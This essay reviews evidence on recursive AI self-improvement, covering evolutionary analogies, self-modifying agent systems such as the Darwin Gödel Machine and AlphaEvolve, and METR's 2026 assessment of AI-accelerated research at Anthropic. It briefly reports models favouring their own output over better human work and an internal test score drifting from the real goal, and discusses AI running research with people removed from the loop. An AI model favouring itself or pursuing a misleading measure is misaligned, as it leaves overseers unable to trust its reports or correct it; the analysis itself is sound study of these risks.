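His own design for a self-reproducing machine has a builder, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The copier duplicates the tape, the builder follows one copy to make a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) adapt this design to self-improvement by replacing the builder with a simulator. Their program runs its own code in the simulator for a limited number of steps,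 evaluates the result and changes the code accordingly. They call this ability introspection. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-improvement only if it is capable of introspection from the start.

They prove some of the mathematics behind the conjecture. In their model, a self-contained program that can deliberately change any part of itself must include a complete description of itself and a way to read and run it. Such a program can turn into any other program in a finite number of changes. But they also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, so a program that can change any part of itself will not necessarily get better.

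By this standard, Zhang and colleagues argue, today's language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly, but their reports about themselves are unreliable. Nobody has shown that a deployed model can inspect and control its own weights, which are far too numerous to fit into its input.

However, the threshold depends on how a system is organised, and an unintelligent system can have the right organisation. A bacterium carries a description of itself in its DNA and reproduces, and a one-line program can print its own code. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply that an AI must be near human level for its improvement loop to start.

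Natural selection always had outside help. It improved living things for billions of years without any model of itself, because the environment tested them. An AI can similarly edit the code that trains its successor, run it and compare the results on a set of tests without simulating itself. Zhang and colleagues regard this dependence on outside tests as a limitation of the systems built so far. They have evidence that the tests matter, since language models that revise their own reasoning without outside feedback often make it worse.

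### Improvement from outside and from within

Natural selection improved the brains of apes without the apes' help. The step from ape to human therefore shows what a mindless process can do to a mind below human level. For a self-improvement loop to start below human level, a mind at that level must improve its own design or its successor's, and the evolutionary record contains no example of this.

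The closest case to such a loop is culture, in which minds add to the knowledge that makes them more capable. Culture grew rapidly only in the human line. Chimpanzees have had just as long since the two lines split, but have built up nothing comparable. On this evidence, minds at the level of a chimpanzee are too weak to keep the loop going.

One reply is that no animal has ever had the means to redesign its brain. *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a forum post from 2014, argues that access to one's own code is not enough, since people can buy their DNA sequence for a few thousand dollars and none has started an intelligence explosion. Commenters answered that people can read their DNA but can barely understand it, and cannot rewrite their brains. It would also take years to find out whether a few edits to a child's DNA had made the child more intelligent, while a programmer can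 often test a change in minutes. If these obstacles stopped even the cleverest people, then the fact that apes never redesigned themselves is little evidence of how intelligent an AI must be when its code is a file that it can edit.

That reply does not cover culture, which requires no access to the brain. For culture, the better answer is that the loop began in ancestors much less able than modern people. Some australopiths, whose brains were hardly larger than a chimpanzee's, made stone tools, and in Henrich's account such know-how then favoured larger brains. But more than 2.5 million years passed between those tools and the first farms. Hall notes that Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, kept essentially the same technology for 100,000 years, although he admits that his source was already out of date. Cultural accumulation could apparently start at a low level of ability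 and then stay slow for a very long time.

While our ancestors were slowly improving their tools, natural selection was also improving the brains that used them. The equivalent for a weak AI would be human developers who keep making it more capable, and a loop that depends on them is not closed.

An AI loop can combine a weak mind with automated search, which early humans could not do. Random changes and a reliable test are enough for natural selection, so even Yudkowsky's mice could make progress if something else tested their guesses. Guessing better than chance then reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose one random change in a million improves a program, and a developer can run 100 tests at a time. The table gives the average time to find one improvement.

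| Quality of the guesses | Tests needed | If a test takes a minute | If a test takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1,000,000 | 7 days | 190 years |
| 10 times better than chance | 100,000 | 17 hours | 19 years |
| 1,000 times better than chance | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 10 weeks |

The minimum ability an AI needs depends on what it is trying to improve, because some changes take much longer to test than others. If each test takes a minute, a nearly mindless program can make useful progress, but if each takes a week, the search is hopeless unless the guesses are very good. Making a piece of code run faster is close to the one-minute case, and inventing a new way to train large models is close to the one-week case. A loop might start early on improvements that are quick to test and get stuck when only slow-to-test ones remain.

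AI also inherits programming languages, training methods and a large body of published research, so it does not have to begin where the australopiths did. This makes an early start to the loop considerably more plausible, but the evidence for it comes from human engineering rather than evolution, because people with human-level intelligence made those tools and natural selection had nothing like them.

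### Whether human level is a single point

Saying that a loop starts below human level assumes a scale on which AI can be above or below people. On Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into one small dot, because their brains are almost identical in design. Some people have inferred from this that AI will pass through the whole human range very quickly.

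Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, rejects this inference. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look much the same, though some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may simply have a broken fuel tank, which could be fixed in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is done. A car built from scratch might match the slow one's speed and still be two centuries of engineering behind, so matching it doesn't mean the new car will soon go very fast. Similarly, the most intelligent people may have working versions of a design that is slightly damaged in others.

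Harmful mutations could produce such differences. New ones keep appearing as selection removes old ones, so people would still vary in intelligence even if a better brain were very hard to design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI did not advance rapidly from a dead brain's level of ability, which is zero.

Her argument removes the similarity of human brains as a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but AI could still do so. It also weakens the claim in bhauth's essay that the few genetic changes between an average person and a genius show that returns are not diminishing near human level. The comparison with chimpanzees is less affected, because a chimpanzee's brain is not a damaged human one.

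A single scale also works poorly for a system that is far ahead of people in some skills and behind them in others. Yudkowsky allowed for this in a footnote, imagining an AI that finds large prime numbers much faster than a lizard but still lacks something vital that mice have. By late 2026, the differences between skills were extreme. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that mathematicians had solved with AI since September.

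The same month, Epoch AI published a test of ordinary office and research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks that Epoch's staff do, graded by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. An earlier report on the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), gives some reasons for the gap between benchmarks and work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Real jobs also require a worker to gather context and decide what matters.

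Some weaknesses that Hong found would be especially harmful in a self-improvement loop. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI with that bias might keep a worse successor because it resembled the AI's own work.

An average across skills would hide such a weakness, and a closed loop can fail because it lacks one necessary skill. When people remain in the loop, they can supply that skill. Thezvi's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites METR's estimate that AI was already making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. These models could speed up research without being able to take it over.

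In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested the relevant skill more directly by asking leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains. This is an early result based on a single method, but a closed loop would have to do this kind of research without people.

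### What this means for the three claims

Evolution supports the claim that an AI's improvement loop can start below human level, but only in principle. It rules out the objection that a designer must be as intelligent as its product, but it doesn't show how able the AI must be. The practical case depends on tests that take little time and compute and on human-made tools, and it is strongest for narrow improvements to software.

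The step from apes to humans gives some support to the claim that AI will not pause at human level, though culture may account for much of that difference. Mathematics provides better evidence. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 71 per cent on a contest for school students, and 22 months later AI proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. But proofs are unusually easy to check, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) raises the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

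The remaining claim, that AI never matches the human mix of skills, fits the models of late 2026 well, but the comparison with evolution adds no evidence for it. An uneven mix of skills also doesn't make a closed loop easier to start if the missing skills are the ones that research requires. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be unable to choose a good experiment or recognise that someone else's method is better than its own.

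## What closed loops built so far have achieved

Researchers have built several systems in which a program proposes changes to other programs, tests them and keeps the better ones. People still do part of the work in all of them, but a few come close to the loop in the argument. How well they support the argument depends largely on where the changes come from, since a system that draws on human knowledge is not searching blindly. It also depends on whether later rounds bring larger gains than earlier ones.

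### Random mutation of learning programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google system that searches for learning algorithms, is the closest of these to natural selection. Each candidate is a short program with one part that sets up the memory, one that makes predictions and one that learns from the right answers. The instructions come from a list of 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, from which the researchers deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

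The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle the system picks about ten programs at random, copies the one with the best score, usually makes a random change to the copy, and removes the oldest program from the population. The change may add or delete an instruction, fill one of the three parts with random instructions, or alter a detail of an instruction, such as where it stores its result.

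Good programs are extremely rare in this space, perhaps only one in 10¹² even for a trivial task, and pure random guessing made too little progress. Each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, and experiments typically ran for five days on 100 to 1,000 cores. That is between 86 billion and 4.3 trillion programs, more than the number of individuals who lived during the evolution from ape to human, although each trial took less than a millisecond.

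Starting from nothing, the search found a small neural network that learns by gradient descent. On the harder task of telling two kinds of tiny photographs apart, its best programs did better than a simple network of that sort. These programs used several techniques that researchers had worked out years before, such as averaging a network's weights during training. Real and colleagues also started some searches from an existing method. When training data was scarce, the programs in these searches evolved something like dropout, a standard way to stop a network from memorising its examples.

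So a process with no understanding of learning can produce methods of learning, which is premise (1) on a very small scale. Byrnes doubted that a blind search could find a new way to learn if every trial took weeks on a supercomputer. AutoML-Zero does not settle that, because its trials were very quick. It was also an open loop, since mutations stayed random however well the evolved programs learned. People supplied the tasks, the scoring rule and the division into setup, prediction and learning. That division already includes the idea that a program should learn from some examples and then be tested on new ones.

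### A language model in place of mutation

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a population and selection as biological evolution does, but its variation is not blind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model rewrites some of the better programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best go into later rounds.

Google DeepMind reported gains in several areas that matter to AI development:

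- AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best known method, which follows from an algorithm of 1969, needed 49.
- A scheduling rule that it wrote for Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power.
- It made an important operation in the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23 per cent faster, which shortened training by 1 per cent.

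Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so the last of these gains does feed back into the search. But a model that gets 1 per cent more training for the same money is hardly any better at finding the next saving, so the feedback would soon die out by itself.

Google DeepMind also tested the system with parts removed. On two mathematical problems, the results got worse when every proposal started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. They also got worse when the system used only a small language model. Building on earlier results and the quality of the proposals therefore both contributed.

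The guesses come from a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human code and mathematics, so human knowledge guides this search. People also tell it what to look for. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, the user supplies a description of the problem and a simple starting program. It also found that experts spent many months refining their set-ups and often noticed a missing constraint only after seeing the first results.

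Other groups have copied the design. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the method does not depend on Google's own software. None of this is evidence of acceleration, because a better way to multiply matrices, though useful, does not make AlphaEvolve noticeably better at the next problem.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

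In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the product of each round of self-improvement carries out the next round. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) has the system test its changes instead.

The system improves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the program that gives it tools and organises its work. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reviews records of its own attempts at test problems, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version enters the archive as long as it can still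 edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

A run lasted 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one benchmark. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a more precise editing tool and began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

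Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original agent, kept unchanged, making all the modifications. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In another version, the system had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made all later progress harder. The full system beat both. The comparison with the fixed agent is the most direct test of premise (4) so far, because both systems used the same language model and differed mainly in whether improved agents made the later modifications.

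The archive mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that did worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Eighty rounds were enough because the changes were educated guesses, generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose training already covered how people build software tools. The model and the rules for managing the archive stayed fixed throughout, so the loop improved only the software around the model. That software also helped other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original agent, it scored 19 per cent, and in the evolved agent it scored 59.5 per cent.

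Some of the gain may be specific to the benchmark used during evolution. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, against 20 per cent for the original agent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred much better, doubling the original agent's score on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving, and they expect the frozen language model to limit what the system can do.

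Several later systems loosen one of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agent to develop by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. In Hyperagents, discussed in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. This comes closer to what Yudkowsky called the meta level, but it is still unusual. According to Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, many current systems keep their improvements without altering the procedure that produces them.

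### Agents that train models

The main limit on the Darwin Gödel Machine is that it cannot retrain its language model. Researchers at Amazon automated part of this work, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents entered a public contest run by the chip company Nvidia, in which all entrants tried to make the same 30-billion-parameter model better at logic puzzles. The contest had about 4,000 entries.

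Each round used eight agents. One repeated the standard training to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change to the data or the method. Another agent then compared the results and rewrote the plan for the next round. No person intervened before the final entry, which placed eighth. The best human entry scored 0.87.

| Round | Internal test score | Contest score |
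|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents raised the internal score sharply by concentrating on equation puzzles, the type on which the model seemed weakest, but the contest score hardly changed. The planning agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading, and in the next round asked for changes that would help in the contest even if they lowered the internal score.

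Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery that went beyond ordinary optimisation. The skill is useful for a self-improvement loop, which can easily go wrong by pursuing a bad measure. But the agents noticed the problem because they could see the contest scores, and people had already written fixed instructions for the planning agent to trust those scores over the internal ones. An AI trying to build a better researcher would have no such leaderboard.

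The gain per round fell from 0.02 to 0.01, but four rounds with scores given to two decimal places are too few to establish a slowdown. Gains may also simply have become harder to make near the top of the contest. The improved model never trained its successor. Every round started from the same base model and human-checked training code, and only the search plan and a record of findings carried over.

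Shi and colleagues chose this design after an earlier one failed. They had first given the agents specialised roles and let them build on one another's unfinished work, as a human team would, but unnoticed differences accumulated along with the intended changes. Researchers can repeat a small model's training run many times to check whether an improvement is real, but here each repetition was long and expensive. Natural selection could build on its successes because many animals carried each variant, whereas a few dozen trials aren't always enough to distinguish a success from a lucky result.

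Shi and colleagues have since run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but they have no human results at those sizes for comparison.

Human know-how still makes a large difference to this kind of work. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours and one processor to improve small language models. They then turned human experience of training into written workflows and rules for the agents to follow. With this help, the score of an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.13 to 19.58.

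The NanoGPT speedrun gives a better idea of what agents can add after people have made the easier improvements. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and in about two years they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. METR very roughly estimates that each percentage point of improvement costs about $2,500 when people do the work. The volunteer who maintains the project thought that 70 per cent of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. More capable models have come out since.

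These systems needed far fewer trials as their guesses improved. AutoML-Zero tested billions of programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents, and the Amazon system used 32 agents over four rounds. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the trend is clear, and the improvement came mostly from models that had learned from human writing. Systems built on such models start from what people have already discovered, so they fit the cultural account better and are poor examples of a mindless process outpacing evolution.

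### The loop inside Anthropic

The most productive loop so far is a whole company, where people and AI models work together on the next models. METR examined this process at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's staff saw internal surveys, results from unreleased models, and data on computing power, and held about 15 interviews.

METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not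 cause the speed-up.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2. On this simple reading, progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

People still run the process, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying METR's report concludes that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

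Informal polls at Anthropic gave much higher figures. Users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

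Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa uses this figure in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* to argue that coding agents alone have probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double their code output. An eightfold increase suggests that they can partly replace other work with code. It could also mean that much of the extra code is of little value. One commenter observed that easier coding had let people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

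The gain for individuals is 12-fold, according to the polls, but the gain in the models' progress is only about twofold. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration. The rest would be imperfect closure in Burtsev's model, which is the part of each gain that testing, training and waiting for computers use up before it reaches the next system.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Outsiders can't check METR's estimate of AI's share. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check.

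The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic then adopted a training method that OpenAI had adopted a year or more earlier. The method produces reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models began to improve about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models. Nostalgebraist argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI and that Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

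This would explain the timing at least as well as AI assistance does. METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and its claim about AI applies to the acceleration as it stood a year later. The public data cannot separate the two explanations, and most of the evidence that might do so is redacted.

The measure may also overstate the real improvement, as METR acknowledges, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could reliably complete grew far more slowly from June to October than those trends predicted.

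OpenAI's record shows an even sharper acceleration, though it is less connected to AI doing AI research. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which measures a model's error in predicting text after its first stage of training. The text was code from OpenAI's private codebase. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, analysed the figures with two colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

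That does not mean OpenAI's models were gaining ability seven times as fast, because the loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training, and nobody knows how low it can go. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. The post also reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

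In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The forum user gw (2026), drawing on public information, explains it similarly in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then two years of human research produced results all at once. Both explanations suggest that the break in OpenAI's curve is weak evidence for a feedback loop. But Pachocki also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and he thinks pretraining research could see a flood of advances as soon as 2027, as mathematics did in 2026.

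Anthropic replied in December with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure is useful, but warns that it ignores reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. If AI mainly speeds up that stage, loss would not show the speedup.

### Hardware and the outside world

Interest in such loops has spread beyond the leading companies. In October 2026, Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reported that researchers in China had proposed ranking AI systems by how far they can improve themselves, from Level 1, where people do most of the development, to Level 5. That month the computer scientist Peter Bentley objected that hardware and real-world testing stay outside the loop.

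Every system described here relies on people for its computers, and often for its tests as well. The agents in the Amazon experiment could change the training data and the code, but they could not make another processor. Natural selection needed no outside supplier, because animals grew their own bodies from what they ate and were tested by the world they lived in.

People have begun using AI to design hardware. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists circuit design among the uses of AlphaEvolve. But designing a circuit takes much less time than building a factory to produce it.

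The need for hardware and testing limits what a loop can do more than whether one can start. Anthropic's models improved faster even though their training compute did not grow any faster, so a loop can gain speed while people supply hardware at the usual rate. Testing is a more serious obstacle in some fields than in others. A computer can check a proof or a piece of code, while a new drug has to go through trials in patients. AI research is in between. Most of its experiments run on computers, but many are slow and costly, and the final test of a model is how it behaves in use.

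### Testing the prediction of a stall or a breakthrough

The small systems give only weak support to Yudkowsky's prediction that a self-improving mind would either stall or shoot upwards. They mostly fit the first outcome. Their gains fell off, or their designers stopped them before anyone could see whether progress would slow. But the designers had fixed the language model, the tests or the starting code, and a search that can change only a few parts will run out of improvements to those parts, whatever the returns on intelligence are.

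The loop at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's prediction. For about a year it has neither stalled nor exploded, and people have been able to follow it, though perhaps with difficulty. He could fairly reply that people still do the essential work, so this is not yet a mind improving itself. But then his prediction does not cover the period in which AI is a valuable but incomplete researcher. Christiano expected such a period, and the record supports him on this point.

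A constant doubling of the pace would not be a runaway loop, either, because progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. In a self-amplifying loop, each generation of models would boost research more than the last, raising the speed-up from 2 to 3 and then higher. So far there is only a hint of this. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure of 1.9, which includes newer, unreleased models, is higher, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

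METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happens, the loop would be closed enough to test Yudkowsky's prediction as he stated it.
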